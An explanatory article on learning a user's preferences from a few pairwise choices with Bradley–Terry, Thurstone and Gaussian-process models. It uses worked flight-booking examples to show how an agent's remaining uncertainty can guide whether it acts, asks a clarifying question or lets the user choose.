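# Learning a user's preferences from a few pairwise choices, and using the remaining uncertainty to decide when an agent should defer

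## What is the problem, and which ideas does it rest on?

Preference learning uses statistics to estimate what a person wants from their choices. An agent, which is software that acts on someone's behalf, needs such an estimate whenever its instructions leave something open, and it often has only a few choices to learn from. If the agent also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, it can use that uncertainty to determine whether to act alone or let the user decide.

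Suppose a travel agent of this kind has watched its user book twice. The first time, the user paid €30 extra for a flight that was an hour shorter. The second time, the user turned down a flight that would have saved two hours for €200. For the third trip, a non-refundable direct flight costs €240 more than the connecting one and arrives four hours earlier, which works out to €60 for each hour saved. The user has paid €30 to save an hour and refused to pay €100 an hour, so the agent can infer very little about whether the user would pay €60. It can buy the expensive ticket anyway or let the user choose.

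### Why comparisons, and why so few

In each booking, the user chooses between two options, which gives the agent one pairwise comparison. The agent could also use written instructions or ratings, but both have drawbacks.

Written instructions leave out most of the preferences an agent needs to know. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "book a flight to London", which doesn't mention budget, departure time or layovers. A more capable model cannot work these out by reasoning for longer, and sometimes the user cannot supply them either. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often know too little about a feature to have a settled preference about it. They tested five frontier models as shopping assistants for simulated users of this sort, and none got above 56% accuracy in five turns of conversation. The models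 could find the items, but the conversations did little to help users work out what they wanted. Most travellers can choose between two flights, even though few could say to the nearest ten euros what an hour is worth to them.

Ratings are hard to compare because they depend on a scale that people use inconsistently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out that people need careful training to learn which score goes with what, and that even then the scale shifts between people, and within one person from day to day. Comparisons need no scale, and in a study with eight participants, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people compared faster than they rated and agreed with each other more when comparing, though eight is a small sample. Ratings have advantages too. According to *Selecting the Best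 Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be cheaper and easier to give, and a comparison can be wasted on what turn out to be the two worst items. Comparisons do far better when the task is to rank the top contenders. A travel agent usually faces that task, since ordinary search filters remove the absurd flights and leave a close call between decent ones. It can also collect comparisons without extra effort from the user, who has to book something anyway.

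The agent still has few choices to learn from. There are r(r − 1)/2 possible pairs among r options, so twenty flights make 190 pairs, and someone who flies four times a year settles four of them a year. Each answer is a single yes or no. The agent could also ask the user about hypothetical pairs, but each question has an interruption cost, the time and effort it takes from the user. An agent that asks thirty questions before each booking doesn't save the user any work.

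### From choices to utilities

A utility is a number for how much a user values an option, with higher numbers for preferred options. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) starts from a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that justifies using such numbers. If a person's preferences are consistent (the person never ranks x above y and also y above x, and the rankings never form a cycle), then some assignment of numbers reproduces them. For the flights, a simple version measures utility in euros, as the value of an hour times the hours saved, minus the extra price. If an hour is worth €50 to the user, the direct flight on the third trip has a utility of 4 × 50 − 240, which is €40 worse than the connecting one.

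People are not that consistent. The psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in 1927 that an observer who judges the same pair on different occasions gives different answers. This randomness, which remains even when the utilities are known, is called choice noise. A choice model is the assumed rule that links utilities to the probability of each choice.

In the model of Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the value a person perceives in an option varies around its utility from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the two errors are independent, their difference has standard deviation √2·σ, which gives

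P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·σ) )

where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is the simplest of five versions, and Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". A fuller version lets each item fluctuate by its own amount and lets the errors move together, as when a generous mood makes both items look better. But it takes much more data: Thurstone calculated that it needs at least five items, hence ten pairs, with enough repeated judgements of each pair to give a reliable proportion. A travel agent typically sees a pair once, so it has to make do with the simple versions.

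The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This model makes the same assumptions, except that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed. Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one is better by one unit, its chance rises to 73%, by two units to 88%, and by five units to 99.3%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing. The size of the noise determines the size of the unit. If one unit is €20 in the travel agent example, a user who values an hour at €50 would choose to pay €30 to save an hour in 73% of cases, and would take the direct flight on the third trip in only 12%.

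Stanford's *Glossary* to its textbook on preference learning treats the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as practically similar for most applications, but they differ when one option is much better than the other. With noise of equal variance, a user facing a five-unit difference picks the worse option about once in 150 choices under Bradley–Terry and about once in 340 under Thurstone's model. This can matter a little when one odd booking is half the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe Bradley–Terry as the predominant choice in machine learning but warn that real data may not follow it. A mismatch between the choice model or the prior and how the user really chooses is called misspecification.

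### What the agent still does not know

The prior is the agent's probability distribution over possible utilities before it sees any choices, and the posterior is its distribution afterwards. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that an hour is equally likely to be worth €20, €50 or €80 to the user. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the observed bookings given that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After the two bookings, the posterior probabilities are roughly 20%, 38% and 42%. The agent now has some evidence against €20, but almost none to help it distinguish between €50 and €80.

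A point estimate replaces this spread with a single best guess. The average of the posterior is about €57 an hour, just under the €60 that the direct flight costs, so an agent that uses the average buys the connecting flight. The most probable value is €80, so an agent that uses that value buys the direct flight. Both are reasonable summaries of the same posterior, but they lead to opposite choices, and neither indicates that the decision was close.

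Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the agent's doubt that more information from the user could remove. It is easy to confuse with choice noise, because both can produce the same prediction. Suppose the agent predicts a 50% chance that the user would take the direct flight. It may be certain that an hour is worth €60 to the user, in which case the user is indifferent between the two tickets. Or it may think €20 and €100 are equally likely, in which case one of the tickets is a €160 mistake, and a single well-chosen question would probably reveal which.

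Much of the literature calls irreducible noise "aleatoric". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, classify an ambiguous user request as aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the task itself. But the user can clear it up, so for an agent learning one person's preferences, the ambiguity counts as epistemic. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, matches the assistant's response to the source of its doubt. If the assistant doesn't know a general preference, it might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows the general preference but the moment is unclear, it might ask whether the user is working on the screen right now. If a sensor is malfunctioning, it may do better to wait.

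The agent's probabilities, whatever their source, are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the things the agent gives an 80% chance should happen.

### Acting, asking and deferring

On the third trip the agent has three options. It can act by buying the ticket that looks best under its posterior. It can ask a clarifying question, such as whether the user would pay €50 to save an hour, then update the posterior with the answer and buy a ticket itself. Or it can defer by showing the user both flights and letting the user pick.

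Asking and deferring both interrupt the user, but only deferring lets the user make the decision. When an agent asks for clarification, as Lin and colleagues put it, "the agent retains control", and the answer tells it only about what it asked. A user may agree that saving an hour is worth €50 and still want the connecting flight because a friend lives near the layover. The agent's model doesn't include friends, but a user who sees both tickets can take this one into account without explaining. Deferring leaves the user with the work of choosing, although it gives the agent another pairwise comparison. The value of deferring is the expected utility gained by letting the user decide instead of taking the option that looks best to the agent, and it has to be weighed against the burden of the interruption.

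Not every framework includes all three. Dong and colleagues' agent can either clarify or commit, so it eventually makes the decision itself, however uncertain it remains.

### Where the ideas come from

The choice models come from psychometrics, the measurement of psychological quantities. Thurstone wanted to compare things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings. At about the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rank chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts how the subject then saw almost no work for a quarter of a century, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden extended this family of models to options described by their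 features, such as price, work that earned him a Nobel prize in 2000. Stanford's *Human Preference Models* includes a standard application, estimating what a driver will pay for a better route, that closely resembles the travel agent's problem.

In decision analysis, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, measured the value of information by how much it improves the decision that follows. Research on preference elicitation applied this idea to choosing which questions to ask a person when there is time for only a few.

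Machine learning took up these ideas later. In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani fitted utilities with Gaussian processes, flexible models of an unknown function that also estimate their own uncertainty. The best-known use today is in training language models, where RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls Bradley–Terry the backbone of reward modelling, which turns human comparisons into a score for the model to maximise. That work typically pools a great many comparisons from many people, whereas the travel agent has one person and two bookings. Research on the uncertainty of language-model agents is newer still, and the collection that Lin and colleagues surveyed contains almost none from before 2024.

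### What has to hold

For the scheme to work, the agent must infer the user's utilities well, its uncertainty about them must be calibrated, and its decision rule must use that uncertainty properly when choosing whether to defer. Any one of these requirements can fail even when the other two are met.

An agent that ignored the bookings and relied only on its prior could be perfectly calibrated across all its users. It would also be nearly useless, because it would never learn that this user hates long layovers and would keep asking the user to make decisions it could have inferred from the bookings.

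An agent can do harm by being either overconfident or underconfident about a user's preferences. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, describes this problem for Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of preferences at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. If the posterior is overconfident, the method settles too early on whatever looks good, and if it is underconfident, the method wastes rounds on poor options. Similarly, the travel agent could buy the wrong ticket without asking if it is overconfident, or bother the user about every seat if it is underconfident.

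The decision rule is the easiest of the three to overlook. A rule that defers whenever confidence drops below 70% treats a €5 seat upgrade and a non-refundable long-haul ticket alike. A rule may also hardly respond to uncertainty at all. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which robotic agents kept complying despite uncertainty about what they were perceiving and what was physically possible. They point out that a model can produce a relevant uncertainty signal that the part of the system choosing the actions never uses, so bad calibration need not be the cause.

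## How does a model infer utilities from a few choices?

When only one number is unknown, such as how much the user values an hour, using the user's choices to update the prior takes a few lines of arithmetic. The update is harder when the user cares about many features or when the shape of the utility function is unknown. Some facts about a user's preferences stay hidden however many choices the agent sees.

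### Two bookings, worked in full

Suppose the travel agent has a new user. It considers four possible values for an hour of this user's time, £10, £30, £50 and £70, and initially gives each a probability of 0.25. It assumes that the user follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of £40, so a utility difference of £40 counts as one unit in the logistic formula. The user pays £60 more for a flight that saves 2 hours, but on the next trip declines to pay £120 more to save 2 hours.

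If an hour is worth £10 to this user, saving 2 hours is worth £20, so paying £60 for it leaves the user £40 worse off. A £40 loss is one unit, so the user would pay with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.269. Paying £120 would leave the user £100 worse off, which is 2.5 units, so the user would decline with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2.5) = 0.924. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by both probabilities. Repeating these steps for the other three values fills in the table.

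| Value of an hour | Pays £60 | Declines £120 | Prior × both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0.269 | 0.924 | 0.25 × 0.269 × 0.924 = 0.062 | 0.17 |
| £30 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.25 × 0.500 × 0.818 = 0.102 | 0.28 |
| £50 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.25 × 0.731 × 0.622 = 0.114 | 0.31 |
| £70 | 0.881 | 0.378 | 0.25 × 0.881 × 0.378 = 0.083 | 0.23 |

The products add up to 0.361, and dividing each of them by this total gives the posterior.

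The agent has learned very little. Its average estimate has risen from £40 to £42 an hour, and the standard deviation has only fallen from £22 to £20. The £60 booking alone raised the average to £49, but the refusal to pay £120 then lowered it to £42 without narrowing the spread.

The agent learns little from these two choices because they are noisy. With a noise scale of £40, neither choice would be very surprising under any of the four values. Even a user who values an hour at £10 would pay the £60 about one time in four. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Two comparisons could therefore give at most two bits, enough to single out one of four equally likely values, but these two bookings reduced the agent's uncertainty by only about 0.04 bits. If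 the user made the same pair of choices five times, for ten bookings in all, the standard deviation would still be about £14.

The agent can also use the posterior to predict the user's next choice. Suppose the next short flight costs £90 more and again saves 2 hours. The user would buy it with probability 0.15, 0.32, 0.56 or 0.78, depending on which of the four values is right. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the posterior, is 0.47.

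This multiplication assumes that the noise in one choice is independent of the noise in another. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person with noise attached to each option, so the same noise affected every comparison that included that option. A model that treated the comparisons as independent fitted the noise and understated its uncertainty.

### A weight for each feature

Travellers care about more than time and money. The usual extension is a linear utility, which gives each feature of an option a weight and adds up the results:

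u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)

Here φ₁(x) might be the hours a flight saves, φ₂(x) its price and φ₃(x) the number of layovers. The probability of a choice depends only on how the two options differ in each feature. The agent puts a prior on the weights and updates it as in the table, but with five weights and twenty possible values for each, the table would have 3.2 million rows.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) analyses a general form of this model that includes both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model. It fixes the scale by making the weights add up to one. A travel agent could instead divide every weight by the size of the weight on price, which expresses the other weights in pounds. The value of an hour is then the weight on an hour divided by the weight on a pound.

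When options differ in more features, it is harder to tell which ones led to a choice. Suppose the flight that cost £60 more was two hours shorter and also left at nine in the morning, while the cheaper one left at six. If an hour is worth v to the user and avoiding the early start is worth e, the choice depends only on 2v + e. A user with v = £10 and e = £40 would therefore make the same choices as one with v = £30 and e = 0. More bookings of the same kind won't distinguish these users. The agent needs bookings in which departure time and flight length vary independently.

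For this reason, Ge and colleagues treat predicting choices and recovering weights as different goals. If choices contain no noise, the number of comparisons needed to predict most new ones grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Recovering the weights is much harder, and Ge and colleagues prove that even without noise, no method can do it efficiently for every way the pairs might be drawn. They contrast this with an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that the weights of a Bradley–Terry user can be learned efficiently if the pairs vary enough in every direction. A travel agent whose short flights always leave at a convenient time can therefore predict bookings well without knowing whether the user cares about the flight's length or its departure time. Its predictions will become unreliable only when an airline offers a short flight at an inconvenient time, such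 as six in the morning.

Noise also makes prediction hard, at least in the worst case. In the proof, every comparison is between options of nearly equal utility, so the answers are almost coin flips and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the accuracy required. Search filters bring a travel agent somewhat closer to this case, since the options they leave are similar in utility. But the proof counts all wrong predictions equally, and a wrong prediction between two nearly equal flights does the user almost no harm. Ge and colleagues also show that efficient prediction is possible again if the pairs are reasonably spread out and the noise is not too severe near ties.

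### When the shape of the utility is unknown

A linear utility assumes that every hour saved is worth the same, but the second hour may be worth more if it gets the user home before the children go to bed. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot uses comparisons to learn where a person wants it to hit a golf ball. There are eight targets, and the person can prefer them in any order. A linear utility would need a separate feature for the distance to each target, while a more flexible one needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

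Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a standard way to get this flexibility. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Under it, the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how closely the utilities of two options are related. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

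where the lengthscale ℓ determines how quickly the relation fades with distance. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a lengthscale of 1.5 °C in an example about a person's preferred room temperature. Before any data, the utilities of 20 °C and 21 °C then have a correlation of 0.80, while those of 20 °C and 25 °C have a correlation of 0.004. An answer about 20 °C is therefore informative about 21 °C and says next to nothing about 25 °C. If the modeller picks a linear kernel, the method becomes similar to the standard linear model.

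For the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed choices given the utilities, Chu and Ghahramani use Thurstone's model. If the user chose option v_k over option u_k in comparison k, the posterior over the list of utilities f is

P(f | D) = P(f) × Φ(z₁) × … × Φ(z_m) / P(D), with z_k = ( f(v_k) − f(u_k) ) / (√2·σ)

where D stands for the m observed choices. The denominator P(D) does the job that the total of 0.361 did in the table. There it was a sum of four products. Here it is an integral with one dimension for every option the user has compared, and it has no simple formula.

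If the user could report a utility with normally distributed error, as in ordinary regression, the prior and the likelihood of the report would both be bell curves, and so would their product. A comparison only shows which of two utilities is higher. Without noise, the answer rules out every utility function that contradicts it, which leaves a bell curve with one side cut off. Noise makes the cutoff gradual, but the result is still lopsided.

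The effect of one comparison is simple enough to write down. Suppose the agent's prior for the utility difference d between a direct and a connecting flight is normal with mean zero and standard deviation £100, and the choice noise on that difference has a standard deviation of £25. If the user picks the direct flight once, the posterior density is

p(d) = (2/100) · φ(d/100) · Φ(d/25)

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve. This is a skew-normal distribution. It has a long tail to the right, because the direct flight may be far better than the other, and a short one to the left, because the user would rarely pick a much worse flight.

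### Approximating the posterior, and what it costs

The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used, replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the utilities with the highest posterior probability. They prove that finding these utilities is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower local peak. The bell curve has the same curvature as the posterior at that point. Expectation propagation replaces the factor for each comparison with a separate bell curve, then repeatedly adjusts these curves one at a time until together they match the posterior as closely as they can. Bıyık and colleagues describe expectation propagation as more accurate but slower, and use Laplace for its speed.

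With the single choice of the direct flight, the methods already disagree:

| | Average difference | Standard deviation | Chance the rejected flight is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | £77 | £63 | 8% |
| Laplace | £42 | £50 | 20% |
| Expectation propagation | £77 | £63 | 11% |

The Laplace approximation centres its curve on the peak, which lies well to the left of the average, and leaves out the long right tail. It therefore understates both how strongly the user is likely to prefer the direct flight and how uncertain that strength is. It also overstates the chance that the user chose the wrong flight, because its symmetric curve extends too far below zero. Expectation propagation gets the average and standard deviation exactly right here because it has only one comparison to match. The Laplace errors depend on the noise, and would hardly matter if the noise were as large as the prior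 spread, at £100. Laplace would then give an average of £51 instead of £56 and a standard deviation of £81 instead of £83.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, compare the methods on a larger problem. They generated 45 comparisons between 25 points on a wavy curve and gave every method the same prior. The exact posterior was strongly skewed, and neither Laplace nor expectation propagation captured the skew. They report that Laplace generally tends to understate uncertainty and expectation propagation tends to overstate it. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) uses the same curve and finds that Laplace badly underestimates the average and the range of the posterior, even with settings chosen to suit Laplace. Understating uncertainty is usually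 the more dangerous error for an agent that uses its uncertainty to decide when to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues showed that, with Thurstone's normal noise, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, the many-dimensional version of the lopsided curve above. Its formula contains an integral that is hard to compute, so a program has to draw samples from the posterior. The naive method draws functions from the prior and throws away those that contradict the answers, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of comparisons. A better method starts from one sample that fits all the answers, draws a second from the underlying bell curve and joins the two by an ellipse. It then calculates which parts of the ellipse fit all the answers and picks a random point on them, so it never discards a sample.

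Inferring one person's utilities takes little compute. Laplace takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of distinct options. Sampling the exact posterior has a similar n³ bottleneck, and the agent can reuse the samples for any new option. Benavoli and colleagues timed the methods on a related classification task with 1,000 to 4,500 data points. Laplace was the fastest throughout, and exact sampling was faster than expectation propagation above about 2,200 points. A traveller with a dozen bookings provides far less data than this, so speed is a weak reason to prefer Laplace. Habit may be a stronger reason. *DT-PBO* (2025), which learns preferences with decision trees, still uses Laplace and leaves the alternatives to future research. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the exact result doesn't carry over to logistic noise, so an agent that assumes Bradley–Terry has to approximate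 the posterior.

Whichever method it uses, the agent ends up with a prediction for pairs it has never seen. Under Laplace, Chu and Ghahramani give the probability that the user prefers r to s as

P(r over s | D) = Φ( (μ_r − μ_s) / σ* ), with σ*² = 2σ² + Var( f(r) − f(s) )

where μ_r and μ_s are the estimated utilities. The term 2σ² is choice noise and the variance is epistemic uncertainty, so the agent can read off how much each contributes to its doubt.

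The agent also needs values for the kernel's lengthscale and the noise level σ. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that make P(D) largest. They acknowledge that a full treatment would average over all plausible values, but they judged that this would take too much computation. With two bookings, many lengthscales fit about equally well, so an agent that picks one is more confident than it should be.

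### Eight comparisons about butter

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a paper on when a robot should defer to a human, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show how such a posterior changes with more data. In their example, a robot tries to learn how much butter someone likes in a risotto, on a scale from 1 to 9. The person has a definite taste, which the robot can't observe, and answers without noise. In the first eight answers, the person prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 6.5 to 5.5, 3.5 to 8.5, 1 to 9, 7 to 1.5, 4.5 to 7.5, and 3.5 to 4.

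These answers rule out a linear utility. If more butter were always better, 9 would beat 1, and if less were always better, 3.5 would beat 6.5. They also rule out a single peak, because 4 lies between 3.5 and 6.5 but is worse than both. A Gaussian process can fit such a curve even if no one specifies the number of peaks in advance.

However, the answers mention twelve different amounts, which make 66 pairs. The person compared only eight of these pairs directly, and two more preferences follow logically from combining the answers (6.5 beats 3.5, which beats both 4 and 8.5). For the other 56 pairs, the robot relies on the prior's assumption that similar amounts taste similar. For instance, it has no direct evidence on whether 6.5 or 7 is better. After 30 comparisons, the average of the posterior gives the same preferences as the person's true taste.

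Benavoli and Azzimonti's room temperature example shows how more comparisons reduce uncertainty. They simulated a person who compared pairs of whole-number temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, the model's estimates left it unclear whether the person preferred 20 °C or 18 °C. After 40, the model gave a probability close to 1 that 20 °C was better, although the person had still never compared the two directly. The same happened when they added a little noise, which reversed two of the original 19 answers.

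These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated people with one stable taste and one feature to judge. Collecting forty comparisons would also take ten years if each came from a booking by someone who flies four times a year. With so few choices, a travel agent may do better with a linear utility, which is less flexible but uses every booking to estimate the same few weights.

### What choices cannot reveal

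Even after 30 comparisons, the learned butter curve differs in shape from the person's true taste. Benavoli and colleagues explain that more data of this kind would never fix this. If choices contain no noise, they reveal only the order of the options. For example, three flights with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 would produce the same choices as three with utilities of 1, 2 and 300. Benavoli and Azzimonti set the overall scale of their noiseless model to 1 by convention because no data could determine it.

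*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes grouping together all the utilities that would produce the same data. The data can't distinguish between the utilities in a group, but this is harmless if they all lead to the same decision. For example, an agent choosing between two flights with known features only needs to know which has the higher utility for the user.

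A ranking of outcomes isn't enough once the agent has to weigh a gain against a risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields either a win or a loss of 10, with equal probability. A person who compares the three outcomes without noise will rank the win first and the loss last, whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000. But the risky action is better only if the win is worth more than 10. Similarly, a tight connection could save a user three hours or strand them overnight, and a travel agent can't tell whether to book it from the user's ranking of those outcomes alone.

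Noise in the user's choices helps the agent infer utilities. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the utility difference divided by the noise scale, so how often the user picks the worse option indicates how much the options differ. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result of Skalse and colleagues that, under this kind of choice model, the full set of choice probabilities determines the utilities up to an added constant. A user who always picked the better flight, whether it was better by £1 or by £1,000, would give the agent less information.

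The choice frequencies reveal only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise, because doubling both the utilities and the noise scale changes no probability. The travel agent can still estimate the value of an hour in pounds because price is one of its features. It divides the weight on an hour by the weight on a pound, and the unknown scale cancels out. Prices also help when there is no noise. A perfectly consistent user who pays £60 to save 2 hours but refuses to pay £120 for the same saving must value an hour at between £30 and £60. Both calculations assume that a pound always matters equally to the user. If an employer is paying, the weight on price may be close to zero, and the ratio is then a poor measure of what an hour is worth to the traveller.

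The agent also has to be right about the noise in the user's choices, because the less noise it assumes, the surer it becomes from the same evidence. In the worked example, assuming a noise scale of £10 instead of £40 would have cut the standard deviation after the same two bookings to £12 and left the £10 value with a probability of only 1%.

Inferring utilities is harder if the noise differs between pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, which amounts to giving each pair its own noise scale. Suppose the user takes the direct flight in 73% of cases. The flight could be £40 better with a noise scale of £40, or £400 better with a noise scale of £400 because the user pays little attention. If the scale can differ freely between pairs, any utilities that put each pair in the right order will fit the data perfectly,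 so the choices again reveal only an order. The paper also allows for defaults, which pull the user towards one option regardless of its utility, and with these the choices don't reliably reveal even the order. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and a prior only adds the modeller's assumptions about what the data can't determine.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a reason to expect such differences in practice. People almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Since the choice frequencies are nearly the same, Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally important. The paper proves that, in training language models, no method that uses only the order of the answers can always find the best model when improving some answers makes others worse. Repeated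 choices on the same pair could in theory supply the missing frequencies, but real datasets typically contain each pair once, as a user's bookings do.

One way to measure the strength of people's preferences is to ask how much they would pay to get the option they prefer instead of the other. In one study, five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. On judgements held back for testing, a model trained on the stated amounts had a 56% lower squared error than one trained only on choices. The comparison favours the model trained on amounts because the test also measures stated amounts, and the annotators didn't actually pay anything. Still, the gap should have been small if Bradley–Terry had recovered the strength of people's preferences from their choices.

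An agent deciding whether to interrupt its user needs to know how bad a mistake would be, and a preference order doesn't reveal that. If a user always takes the cheaper of two identical tickets and always avoids flights that arrive after a wedding has started, both preferences look equally firm. Choosing the wrong ticket costs a few pounds, and asking would take more of the user's time than it could save.

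## How can an agent get by with so few comparisons?

An agent that sees only a few choices can try to learn more from each one by picking which pairs to show the user. It can also start from a better prior, built from other people's choices, so that it has less to learn. A poor prior can do more harm than a poor question, because it can mislead the agent for years instead of just wasting a few seconds of the user's time.

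### Who picks the pairs

When the travel agent learns from bookings, airlines and search filters determine which pairs of flights it sees. If one flight in each pair is cheaper, shorter and better timed, every user will choose it, however much they value an hour. Even a thousand such bookings would not change the posterior. Ge and colleagues use this case to prove that even noiseless choices can fail to reveal a user's weights.

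An agent needs fewer comparisons if it picks its own pairs. Suppose an hour is worth between £0 and £80 to a user who always answers accurately. The agent asks whether the user would pay £40 to save an hour. If the answer is yes, it asks about £60, and if not, about £20. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions the range is £2.50 wide.

Ge and colleagues extend this search to several features. Their method takes one direction at a time and constructs a pair that splits the remaining range of weights roughly in half. With m features and an allowed error of ε, the number of questions grows in proportion to m·log(√m/ε). For five features, about twenty questions are enough to find weights within 0.05 of the true ones, when the weights add up to one.

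If the answers are noisy, the method repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Suppose the noise scale is a twentieth of the gap between the best and worst possible options. For the same five features, the formula in the proof then requires about 1,400 repeats of each question to be right 90% of the time. The method still counts as efficient because the number of questions grows manageably as the demands rise, but no user would answer that many. The figure is an upper bound, and a Bayesian agent would make better use of the answers. But the proof also assumes that the noise is fresh each time, whereas a person who hears the same question twice will probably remember the first answer. It also assumes that the agent can ask about any pair of options, including flights that no airline sells.

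Picking the pairs matters most when ordinary bookings all look alike. Varied bookings can reveal the weights of a Bradley–Terry user without any questions.

### More information or a better decision

An agent that can ask only one question needs a way to compare the possible questions. In the worked example, the agent's posterior gives probabilities of 17%, 28%, 31% and 23% that the traveller values time at £10, £30, £50 and £70 an hour. On the next trip, a direct flight costs £240 more than a connecting one and saves four hours, which is £60 for each hour saved. The posterior mean is £42 an hour, so the agent will buy the connecting flight unless it learns something new.

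One approach is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, a measure that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. For a yes-or-no question,

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where p is the probability of a yes under each possible set of utilities, both averages are taken over the posterior, and H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the answer in bits. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the utilities, which comes from choice noise. Subtracting one from the other leaves the epistemic part. A question about two nearly identical tickets therefore scores close to zero. The agent can't predict the answer, but it wouldn't learn anything from it either.

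The other approach is to ask the question that most improves the next decision. For each possible answer, the agent works out which ticket it would then buy and what that ticket would be worth on average. It averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer, then subtracts the value of the ticket it would buy without asking.

For a user who answers without noise, the two approaches choose different questions:

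| Question | Information gain | Chance that the answer changes the booking | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay £40 to save an hour? | 0.99 bits | 0% | £0 |
| Would you pay £60 to save an hour? | 0.78 bits | 23% | £9.20 |

The £40 question splits the posterior almost evenly, so the answer gives nearly a full bit of information, but it can't change the booking. Even if the user says yes, only £50 and £70 remain, with an average of £58, and the direct flight still costs slightly too much. A yes to the £60 question, which happens 23% of the time, leaves only £70, and the direct flight is then £40 better than the other.

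Noise in the user's choices reduces both measures. Suppose the agent asks about a four-hour saving at the same hourly prices and the user's noise scale is £40. The first question still gives more information than the second, 0.38 bits compared with 0.29, and is still worth nothing for this booking. The value of the second falls to about £1.50. The agent can compare a value like this with the interruption cost to decide whether to ask.

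A rule based only on the next ticket ignores later trips. If the user flies every month, knowing whether an hour is worth more than £40 to them may improve many later bookings, even though it makes no difference today. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021), in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, raise another objection, to a related rule that favours options likely to beat the current best. Under that rule, the agent takes its estimate of the best option as the truth, so it may never find what the user wants. Their application is tuning hearing aids, where users often don't know their preferences until they hear the difference. They prefer to choose the pair whose answer most reduces the agent's uncertainty about the user's responses. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because information gain also depends on the agent's own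 posterior. An agent that is wrongly certain of the answer will see no point in asking under either approach.

### Finding only the best option

The same difference appears when an agent has many options to sort through. Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample*, study how to order a whole set, such as X-ray images by disease severity. One of their methods selects for comparison the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the posterior. They point out that algorithms designed to find the top few items quickly can be arbitrarily bad at learning the full order.

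In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) present ALEC, a method that looks for only the best option. After each answer, ALEC ranks the options again and asks the user to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. They prove that, in their model, comparing two options directly reduces the uncertainty about their difference more than any other single question can.

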